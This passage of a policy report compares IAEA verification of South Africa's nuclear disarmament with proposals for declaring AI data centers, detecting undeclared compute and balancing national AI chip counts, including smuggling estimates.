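Some measurements were still unfinished in 2010, and by Kelley's account the IAEA needed until 2012 to characterize some of the HEU waste, including mixed drums and heavily contaminated filters. He regards this as an accounting problem that nobody took for a sign of a revived weapons program. The agency had evidently decided it could accept South Africa's declaration without knowing exactly how much uranium was in every drum. That was sensible if the waste could not conceal enough uranium to matter, but nobody outside the agency can check this because the remaining uncertainty is not public.

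The agency also has to renew the conclusion every year. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), it could not do so that year for one state that had received the conclusion before. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that 69 of the 131 countries applying both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol received the broader conclusion for 2019. The agency was still evaluating whether the other 62 had undeclared material or activities.

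### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa was able to keep its HEU after giving up its bombs. Safeguards allow a state to own weapons-usable uranium if inspectors can verify it. Kelley argues that, in practice, whether a state keeps such material depends on how much other governments trust it. Under international pressure, Libya had to give up even a single cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, and the IAEA removed tonnes of material from Iraq.

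The AEC turned some of its stock into less dangerous material. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it would start blending HEU down to below 5% enrichment that September, with inspectors watching. How much HEU it kept is harder to establish. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione 2004) estimated about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and another 55 kilograms at 80%. The total of 385 kilograms is exactly seven times the 55 kilograms in South Africa's first bomb, so the estimate appears to multiply the size of one core by seven, for six bombs and an unfinished seventh. If so, it describes the weapons program better than the stock in 2004. The estimate also fits poorly with Cochran's report that the AEC had re-enriched the 80% uranium from the first device.

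The *Washington Post*'s lower figure for 2015 is about 220 kilograms of former weapons uranium. If that uranium was enriched to 90%, it would contain 198 kilograms of uranium-235, almost eight significant quantities. South Africa has used some of its HEU to make medical isotopes, so the stock has probably fallen. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear policies, gives only a range of 100 to 1,000 kilograms. It lists no enrichment or reprocessing plants in the country, so South Africa could not readily replace what it uses.

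Publishing South Africa's exact figures would help outside researchers, but the IAEA has had them since 1991, and its judgment does not depend on their publication. Cirincione held that questions would remain until South Africa published them. His other concerns, such as reports that former weapons scientists were working in the Middle East, are about the spread of knowledge, which an inventory of uranium would not reveal.

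Letting South Africa keep the HEU probably made an honest declaration easier, because officials who expected to lose whatever they disclosed would have had a reason to hold some back. The disadvantage is that South Africa still has the material. The broader conclusion covers what a state is doing with its uranium, and a state that receives it may still be able to build a bomb.

### Whether another country could repeat it

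South Africa was unusually easy to check. All the HEU it produced came from one plant, whose records survived, and the people who had run the plant were willing to explain them. The government also wanted other countries to believe that it had given up its weapons. Of these advantages, the records were the hardest to replace, because even helpful staff could not have remembered fifteen years of operating data, while inspectors could have learned a lot from good logs without the staff's cooperation.

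South Africa is arguably an exception because its inspection rested on trust. The inspectors came by invitation, studied records that South Africa had chosen to keep, and took many explanations from the people they were investigating. Kelley himself warns that one model does not fit every country, and he calls it a mistake to assume that the IAEA can disarm the next state because it succeeded before.

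The inspectors did more than take South Africa at its word. To hide one extra bomb core, South Africa would have had to conceal about six months of the Y-plant's average output in logs that inspectors checked against other records. Hiding several cores would have been very hard. Trust mattered more for smaller amounts, because the uncertainties in the uranium balance could have hidden one significant quantity. The inspectors could run these checks only because South Africa had handed over the records, so the technical evidence depended in part on its cooperation.

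Several of Kelley's lessons concern what inspectors need when a state is less helpful. He warns that an inspectorate that gives up a right will struggle to recover it, as the IAEA has found with special inspections. He wants inspection teams to include people with broad industrial experience as well as nuclear accountants. In Iraq, inspectors needed a dam expert to evaluate a rumor that a dam project was hiding a reactor. In Libya's missile factories, inspectors found furnaces that could have been adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon stopped regularly inspecting the factories because they handled no nuclear material, which Kelley considers a mistake.

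A new inspectorate might be bolder than an established one. Kelley contrasts the IAEA in Iraq with UNSCOM, the UN commission created after the 1991 war to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM had one task and could risk antagonizing its hosts. The IAEA was often less aggressive because it knew it would have to work with Iraq for years afterward. But the IAEA's long relationship with South Africa gave it time to return to the country's waste drums and draw a conclusion nineteen years after the initial report, which a temporary body could not have done.

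A state's willingness to cooperate can also run out. Libya granted almost every visit the inspectors asked for until the United States and Britain agreed that it had made great progress. After sanctions ended and oil sales resumed, Libya saw little reason to remain open, according to Kelley. Inspectors should therefore collect irreplaceable records and samples while the state still has something to gain from being believed.

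## Declaring and finding data centers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that offers the most detailed guide to what an initial declaration of AI infrastructure would contain. The treaty would put the United States and China in charge and prohibit large training runs. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

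Under the draft, each state would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find its groups of AI chips, gather them into declared sites and send a register to a new technical body. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days.

### What the declaration would list

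The draft's list omits the owner, power capacity and use of each site, and inspectors would need all three. The owner controls access to the site and keeps the purchase records. The power capacity gives a rough check on the chip count. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type, draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip. If a state declares 10,000 H100s in a building with a 40 MW supply, inspectors should ask what the other 30 MW are for. The company may simply have built ahead of its needs, in which case inspectors should find empty racks. The check works only if the state also declares the chip type, because newer chips do more computing per kilowatt.

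The connections matter because chips can train one large model together only if they exchange data quickly. How the chips are used is the hardest entry to verify, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one, and an operator can switch between the two without moving any equipment. A visit would show inspectors only what the chips were doing that day, as with the lathes in Pretoria.

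A declaration also needs a cut-off date. MIRI's draft sets a deadline for the register but no single day on which every state counts its chips. If an owner shipped chips abroad during the 120 days, both countries could count them, or neither could, depending on when each did its count. The draft reduces this risk by requiring 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for every transfer. It also forbids states from splitting up groups of chips to avoid declaring them. A common counting day would be simpler and make the national lists comparable.

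The draft is stricter about destruction than the arrangement with South Africa, which melted down its bomb cores before inspectors arrived. A broken or discarded chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies that it was destroyed under supervision, so a state could not explain a shortfall by saying it had already scrapped the chips.

A list of buildings would miss the computing power that companies rent in other countries. Chinese organizations have used overseas data centers to rent advanced chips they could not buy directly, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting this kind of remote access. In an AI regime, the country with the building could declare the chips and the customer's country could declare the rental contract. Inspectors could compare the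 two declarations, as they did with the AEC's and ARMSCOR's HEU records. They can't make this comparison if only one of the two countries has joined, so MIRI's draft bars states outside the treaty from accessing advanced AI hardware.

### How small a site to include

Scher and colleagues measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A state would have to declare any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025. H100s often come in servers of eight, so a company could keep two servers without declaring them, but if it added a third in the same building, all three would have to be declared. Chips in different buildings count as one group if a fast link connects them or if they work on the same task. The rules also limit total memory, to prevent people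 from spreading a training run over many small groups.

Two other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for controlling AI hardware and found that Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would regulate sites capable of at least 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* those capable of at least 10<sup>18</sup>. Those speeds correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100 graphics processing units (GPUs).

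The right limit depends on which training runs the treaty prohibits. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while Miotti's and Aguirre's plans set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup>. If *N* H100-equivalents work at 40% of full speed, the share assumed earlier, a run of *C* operations takes

*t* = *C*/(*N* × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) seconds

The table applies this formula to undeclared sites of different sizes. The power figures follow from one kilowatt per H100.

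| Undeclared site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 290 days |

Inspectors could overlook a site of 1,000 H100s without much danger if the ban were set at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but the same site could break a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> in a month. Even smaller sites matter under MIRI's draft because it also limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which a hundred H100s would reach in about 29 days.

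Better algorithms would soon weaken either ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for six years, a model that now takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>27</sup>/3<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A treaty that started with the higher ban would then need one close to MIRI's. This is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, which would be much more intrusive than an inventory of buildings.

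Lowering the limit also multiplies the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures cover data centers of every kind, but inspectors may have to go inside a building to learn whether it holds AI chips. The estimates are old for a fast-growing industry, and Pilz and Heim thought they had probably missed some sites, particularly in China.

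The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. An AI inspectorate that checked only sites above 10 MW would have a job of roughly similar size. If the threshold were 0.1 MW, it would have 14 to 43 times as many sites to check as the IAEA. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s corresponds to only about 16 kilowatts, so it would cover still more sites, including university clusters and server rooms in ordinary offices.

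A treaty could require owners to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but have inspectors regularly visit only the large sites and check a random sample of the rest. An owner who hid a small cluster would have broken a clear rule, even if nobody was likely to find the cluster.

### What the main proposals require on entry

Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft requires states to move chips as well as list them. A large data center could stay where it is, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that inspectors cannot be sure what a chip is being used for unless they know where it is and can reach it. They suggest that an inspection team should be able to reach any declared group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

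*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues, is less specific about entry, as is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both include a registry of chip locations, resident inspectors, short-notice inspections, satellite images, interviews and whistleblower protection. Neither sets a size limit, because both cover methods of verification and leave treaty terms to others. The Oxford report adds monitoring of electricity use and inspections of chip factories. Baker and colleagues, who propose six layers of verification, add reports on how owners use their chips and intelligence from intercepted signals.

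Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote for the Existential Risk Observatory and did not propose a treaty of their own, divide the work into keeping declared chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They think the first two are feasible because inspectors can shut down a declared site as a last resort and only a few companies can make advanced chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the size limit falls. Yet the eight proposals give this search less attention than the monitoring of declared sites, and two include no measure for it.

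If a regime tracked every new chip, hidden sites could no longer grow, and inspectors would need to search for them only when a state joined. Most of the risk would then be that the state's initial declaration was incomplete.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about that stage. They think their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, and that checking large data centers would be easy because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. They doubt that any large secret government site exists yet, but expect that to change as governments grasp what advanced AI could do for them. Koopmanschap and Barten agree about large sites that nobody is trying to hide. But they conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which could complete MIRI's prohibited training run in three days or less.

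The 120-day deadline looks realistic for large sites and much too short for small ones. South Africa submitted its list 44 days after signing its safeguards agreement, but it had only fifteen places to list. A government that had to find every group of 17 chips in its universities and companies would probably miss some by accident, and inspectors would have trouble telling an honest omission from a deliberate one. Staggered deadlines, with the largest sites due first, would make an early omission stronger evidence of deception.

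Gathering chips into a few places might become unnecessary if the chips could reliably report how they were being used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms for this, secure against a capable state, would take two to five years to develop. They think owners could retrofit existing chips in one or two more years if inspectors already knew where the chips were, so an inventory would still have to come first.

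### Looking from above

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it must remove, so cooling equipment is the most useful sign in a satellite image. A 10 MW data center typically uses rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

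At 1 MW this sign mostly disappears, because the operator can use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad, and they are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW the whole installation fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognizing data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. They therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

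The result also leaves out the work that false alarms would create. In a hypothetical country with a million buildings large enough to hold a data center, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give inspectors 10,000 buildings to rule out. A second source of information, such as electricity bills, could shorten that list before anyone traveled.

Thermal images can help show whether a known building is running, since an idle data center gives off little heat. Koopmanschap and Barten group thermal images with ordinary satellite images and give no separate detection limit for them. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across and capture a building from the side. But they can photograph only the outside, and a state can refuse to let them into its airspace.

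Koopmanschap and Barten report size limits for regulated sites ranging from 16 to about 1,000 H100s, all well below what satellites can reliably detect. A state could declare every site visible from space and still omit many that the treaty covered.

### Power, paperwork and people

Data centers use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company's records can therefore reveal a data center inside a building that looks like a warehouse. But some factories, telephone exchanges and large cold stores have the same steady demand, and so do cryptocurrency mines, which are halls of computers that earn digital money. The US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. Inspectors would have to look inside a mine to be sure it held no AI chips.

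Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller sites. A demand of 0.1 MW is normal for a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. A site with its own generators might not appear in the grid's records at all, but it would still need fuel, and the supplier would have records of a gas connection or regular deliveries.

Building permits, company reports and sales records can lead inspectors to sites they would not have noticed from above. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, used such documents to identify likely data centers and satellite images to confirm the details. It has placed 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips in identified facilities. Epoch looked only for very large sites and used only public information, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. It could identify the owners of far more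 of the chips, 15.7 million or 78%. Inspectors with access to company records could ask each owner to account for the chips that have not been located.

People who helped build, supply or run a data center can reveal it even if it has no unusual equipment outside. Inspectors could interview builders, electricians, chip suppliers and engineers separately and compare their answers. MIRI's draft provides protected channels and incentives for whistleblowers while states are gathering their chips. These methods work better for large sites, since a container with 100 chips may need only a few trusted people.

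Several weak methods can make a fairly strong search if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods have chances *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and *d*<sub>3</sub> of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *d*<sub>3</sub>)

Suppose three independent methods have chances of 60%, 50% and 40% of detecting a large site. These figures are invented, but they would give an 88% chance that at least one method detects it. For a small site, with invented chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the combined chance is about 32%.

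The formula is too optimistic when the government is hiding the site. Officials may control the electricity company, the permit office and the business register, so these sources could all fail together. Foreign satellites, foreign suppliers' records and people willing to talk would still be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which would matter most for a first declaration by either country.

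A state can hide a site by making it smaller, disguising it or concealing the people and papers involved. Each method adds cost and becomes harder as the site grows. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100s, but they stress that little research exists on this.

The last resort is a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place that another state suspects. Under MIRI's draft, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, can approve these inspections. The council generally takes active decisions by consensus. If that rule covered challenge inspections, either country could block one on its own territory, and they might be used as rarely as the IAEA's special inspections. The two countries would also keep using their own intelligence, and the draft requires the technical body to share information with them.

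### Opening sites that belong to companies

South Africa's government could order the AEC to open its plants. Most AI data centers belong to private companies, which may rent their chips to hundreds of customers under promises of confidentiality. A government would need a law requiring these companies to report their chips and admit foreign inspectors. The United States passed such a law for chemical plants in 1998, after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under MIRI's draft, the companies would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the Constitution would require the US government to pay compensation if it took any over.

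Inspectors need less access to check an initial declaration than to monitor training. They can count chips, read labels, trace cables and measure the power supply without seeing a customer's data or a model's weights. An owner could cover screens and remove documents beforehand, as long as inspectors could still reach every room large enough to hold undeclared chips.

MIRI's draft goes much further for training runs, requiring a company that plans one above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to show the technical body all its code and data. The body's staff would read them under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and would not be allowed to take away storage devices or data. They could still remember what they read, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. A competitor could gain a lot from one good idea, so a company would have reason to resist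 an inspectorate with staff from rival countries. As with the South African bomb designs, a treaty could let only a few specialists see the details and give other inspectors just the results they needed.

Military data centers would be harder to open. MIRI's article on gathering and declaring chips makes no exception for them, with good reason, because a state could otherwise hide any site by putting it on an army base. But the location of a military data center may itself be secret. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their nuclear arsenals. The two countries exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their weapons sites under a classified agreement. A state could likewise share its AI declaration with the other members without making it public. Secrecy would make the declaration easier to sign, but independent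 researchers could not compare it with their own data, and the inspectorate would need to keep more than one copy of its files.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but other governments might not accept it as a party to an AI treaty. It is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for AI.

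### What governments have accepted so far

The United States and China, which would matter most to any such regime, have not announced any commitment to declare data centers or admit inspectors. In September 2026 they set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), describe an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

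The first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States that month, and the two sides set the next for 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods could build some trust, but it would not reveal where either country keeps its chips.

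The incident channel may lead to domestic rules that a declaration would also need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the reports. A government could later use the same staff and legal powers to collect a list of data centers. But experts told VOA they did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

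China's current rules would not produce a full inventory either. They let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A data center that served only its owner or the army would apparently fall outside them. Chinese rules also give independent evaluators no continuing access to a company while it trains a model. Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, has proposed such access, but US regulations do not require it.

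Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

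Each country has also gathered its own partners. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes Pax Silica, a US-led group of 26 signatories that aims to secure the supply of AI hardware, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 and now has 37 members. Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration. A few countries, including Kazakhstan, belong to both groups. The editorial doesn't list inspecting members' data centers among either group's stated aims.

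Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. While that remains US policy, a treaty like MIRI's has little chance. A voluntary exchange of lists covering only the largest data centers would require much less of both countries, and each could check the other's list with satellites it already has.

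## Counting AI chips

Inspectors who can't find every small data center could start with the factories that make AI chips. If they know how many chips have reached a country and can locate nearly all of them, only a few can be in hidden buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred this to searching for data centers, which they thought would be too easy to hide. They also expected companies to become able to train one model across several distant sites, so a hidden project would no longer need one large building.

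### The chip balance

The calculation resembles the uranium-235 balance for the Y-plant, with whole chips in place of kilograms:

*G* = *M* + *I* − *X* − *B* − *N*

*M* is the number of chips the country has made, *I* the number it has imported and *X* the number it has exported. *B* is the number that broke or that owners scrapped, *N* is the number inspectors find on the cut-off day, and *G* is the gap.

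Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has made 50,000 chips, imported 520,000, exported 50,000 and scrapped 20,000. Inspectors should find 500,000. If they find 495,000, the gap is 5,000, or 1% of the expected stock. The missing chips might be in transit, a university might have thrown away broken ones without reporting it, or they might be running in a hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to investigate to find out which.

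A negative gap means the country has more chips than its records explain, so somebody probably smuggled some in or underreported production. A gap of zero is not conclusive either, because if a state smuggles in 5,000 chips and hides them, they appear neither in the recorded imports nor among the chips found, and the balance still closes. The Y-plant's balance had the same weakness with unrecorded feed.

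Something close to a chip balance exists for one company, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, summarizes the figures from a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so, more than a third of the imports, may have gone to China in breach of US export rules, but nobody has shown this publicly, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them did.

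### Who holds the evidence

| Term | Who has records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Foundries (chip factories), memory makers, chip designers | For chips made at home, the state may control all the records |
| Imports and exports | Customs and licensing offices, chip designers, server builders | Chips travel inside servers and through resellers in other countries |
| Failures and scrapping | Owners, and suppliers that replace faulty chips | Owners have little reason to document worthless chips |
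| Chips found | Cloud companies and other owners | Small owners, resold chips and chips still in boxes |

The production records are the strongest. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

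Inspectors can also estimate chip production from memory purchases. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculated that the memory in 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would be enough for about 75,000 of its newer B200s. Inspectors who know how much memory Nvidia bought can work out the most chips it could have made and compare that with TSMC's figures. To conceal a large batch, companies in several countries would have to falsify their records in the same way. The inspectors in South Africa had no such outside check on the country's uranium imports.

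The records become less reliable once the chips leave the factory. Nvidia often sells to companies that build servers, and these may sell to a distributor before the chips reach a data center, so Nvidia may not know who has the chips after that first sale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia books the sale when it delivers to the first customer, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches the chips on.

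### The worldwide count

No government publishes a national chip balance. The best public count is Epoch AI's, which covers the whole world. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten take a similar figure, 20.2 million, from Epoch's data but mistakenly call the units "chips". Epoch converts each chip into H100s according to its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, so an older A100 counts as only about a third of an H100. Epoch estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s. An inspector there would count the 520,000 physical chips, so a declaration has to list the number of each model.

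Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the total to an owner. These chips seem to be the holdings of seven US companies, because Epoch's published figures for those companies add up to the same number. Epoch attributes 71% of the world's computing power, which is 14.3 million H100-equivalents, to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It attributes another 0.85 million to CoreWeave and 0.55 million to Elon Musk's company xAI.

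Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million and smaller or unknown owners hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of these, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the seven companies' figures are right and none of their chips are in a secret government project.

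Epoch estimated who owns most of the 15.7 million rather than tracing individual chips to their owners. Nvidia has said that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch combined this with financial analysts' estimates of each company's share. Google's own chips are simpler to attribute because Google designs them and keeps most of them.

Epoch had better evidence for CoreWeave, which has published its number of chips and its power capacity. Epoch estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. As a check, it applied the ratio of computing power to electricity from another large data center and got 734,000. The 6% difference is small for an outside estimate, but it amounts to 47,000 H100-equivalents at a single, unusually open company.

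The worldwide total has similar uncertainties. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of the range for a given chip and quarter is typically about twice the lower end. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though these are far fewer than Google's. The total also excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

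Simple mistakes can also distort the count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April Epoch corrected a bookkeeping error that had led it to count Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The double-counting had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch attributes to all Chinese companies combined.

Two features of Epoch's count limit its use for checking a national declaration. First, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the count assigns chips to the company that owns them, wherever they are. US companies have built many data centers abroad, so adding up their holdings does not give the number of chips in the United States. Second, the count includes many chips that were not yet running. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The other 20% to 40% were with server builders,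 on the way to customers or waiting for installation. Inspectors who visited only working data centers at that time would have missed them, so a declaration must cover warehouses and shipments as well.

### Chinese production and smuggling

China's balance would be the hardest to draw up, because outsiders know little about two of its terms, domestic production and illegal imports.

Most Chinese production comes from Huawei, which by early 2026 had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An earlier Epoch AI article noted that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024. For 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed 800,000 AI chips, which it said was double the highest public estimate. It deliberately chose a high figure to show that even then Huawei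 would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power. A high estimate is enough for that comparison, but an inspector would need to know whether the number was 400,000 or 800,000. The records of SMIC, the foundry that makes the chips, could answer this, but SMIC is a Chinese company, like Huawei.

Illegal imports are even less certain. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding these to the 1.12 million that Chinese companies made or bought legally gives a national stock of about 1.8 million, but it could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million.

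Epoch reached its figure in two ways. It first added up the chips publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing, about 157,000 in total, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false reports and failed deliveries, then scaled them up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by how much each might sell, and gave a median of 700,000. The similar medians are mildly reassuring, but each range spans roughly a factor of nine or ten, and the two methods use some of the same cases.

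The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch used a range of 10% to 80% for this share, with a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at a rate of 10%, before any discount for allegations that prove false.

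Few of the allegations have been proven in court. Epoch does cite a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global, which involved 1,776 H100s, but the allegations about two other companies, Megaspeed and Supermicro, make up almost 90% of its list. Supermicro is a US server builder, and prosecutors have charged several people who worked there with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that was sending them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

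Further evidence suggests that the trade is large. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

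Looser export controls could make the balance easier to draw up, because legal sales leave licenses and invoices. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The Institute for Progress reported that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million. If Nvidia delivered even half that number, the officially recorded part of China's stock would nearly double.

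An initial declaration would also let China regularize its smuggled chips by listing them, as South Africa listed its HEU, since chips can be counted without establishing how they arrived. A state would be more willing to list such chips if the other members promised not to confiscate them or use the list to prosecute the people who had bought them.

### How many missing chips would matter

Whether a 1% gap is acceptable depends on what the missing chips could do. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is an H100 at 40% of full speed, and that fast links connect the chips. Each then performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes

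10<sup>24</sup> / (3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

The 5,000 missing chips in the invented country could finish it in about six days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which the same chips could perform in a little over three weeks.

The IAEA's significant quantity suggests a way to set a tolerance. For HEU it is an amount of material, because a bomb uses up its uranium. Training does not use up chips, so even one H100 would eventually reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, after about 79 years. A significant quantity of chips therefore needs a time limit. It could be the number that can complete one prohibited run before inspectors are likely to find them:

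*Q* = *C* / (*r* × *T*)

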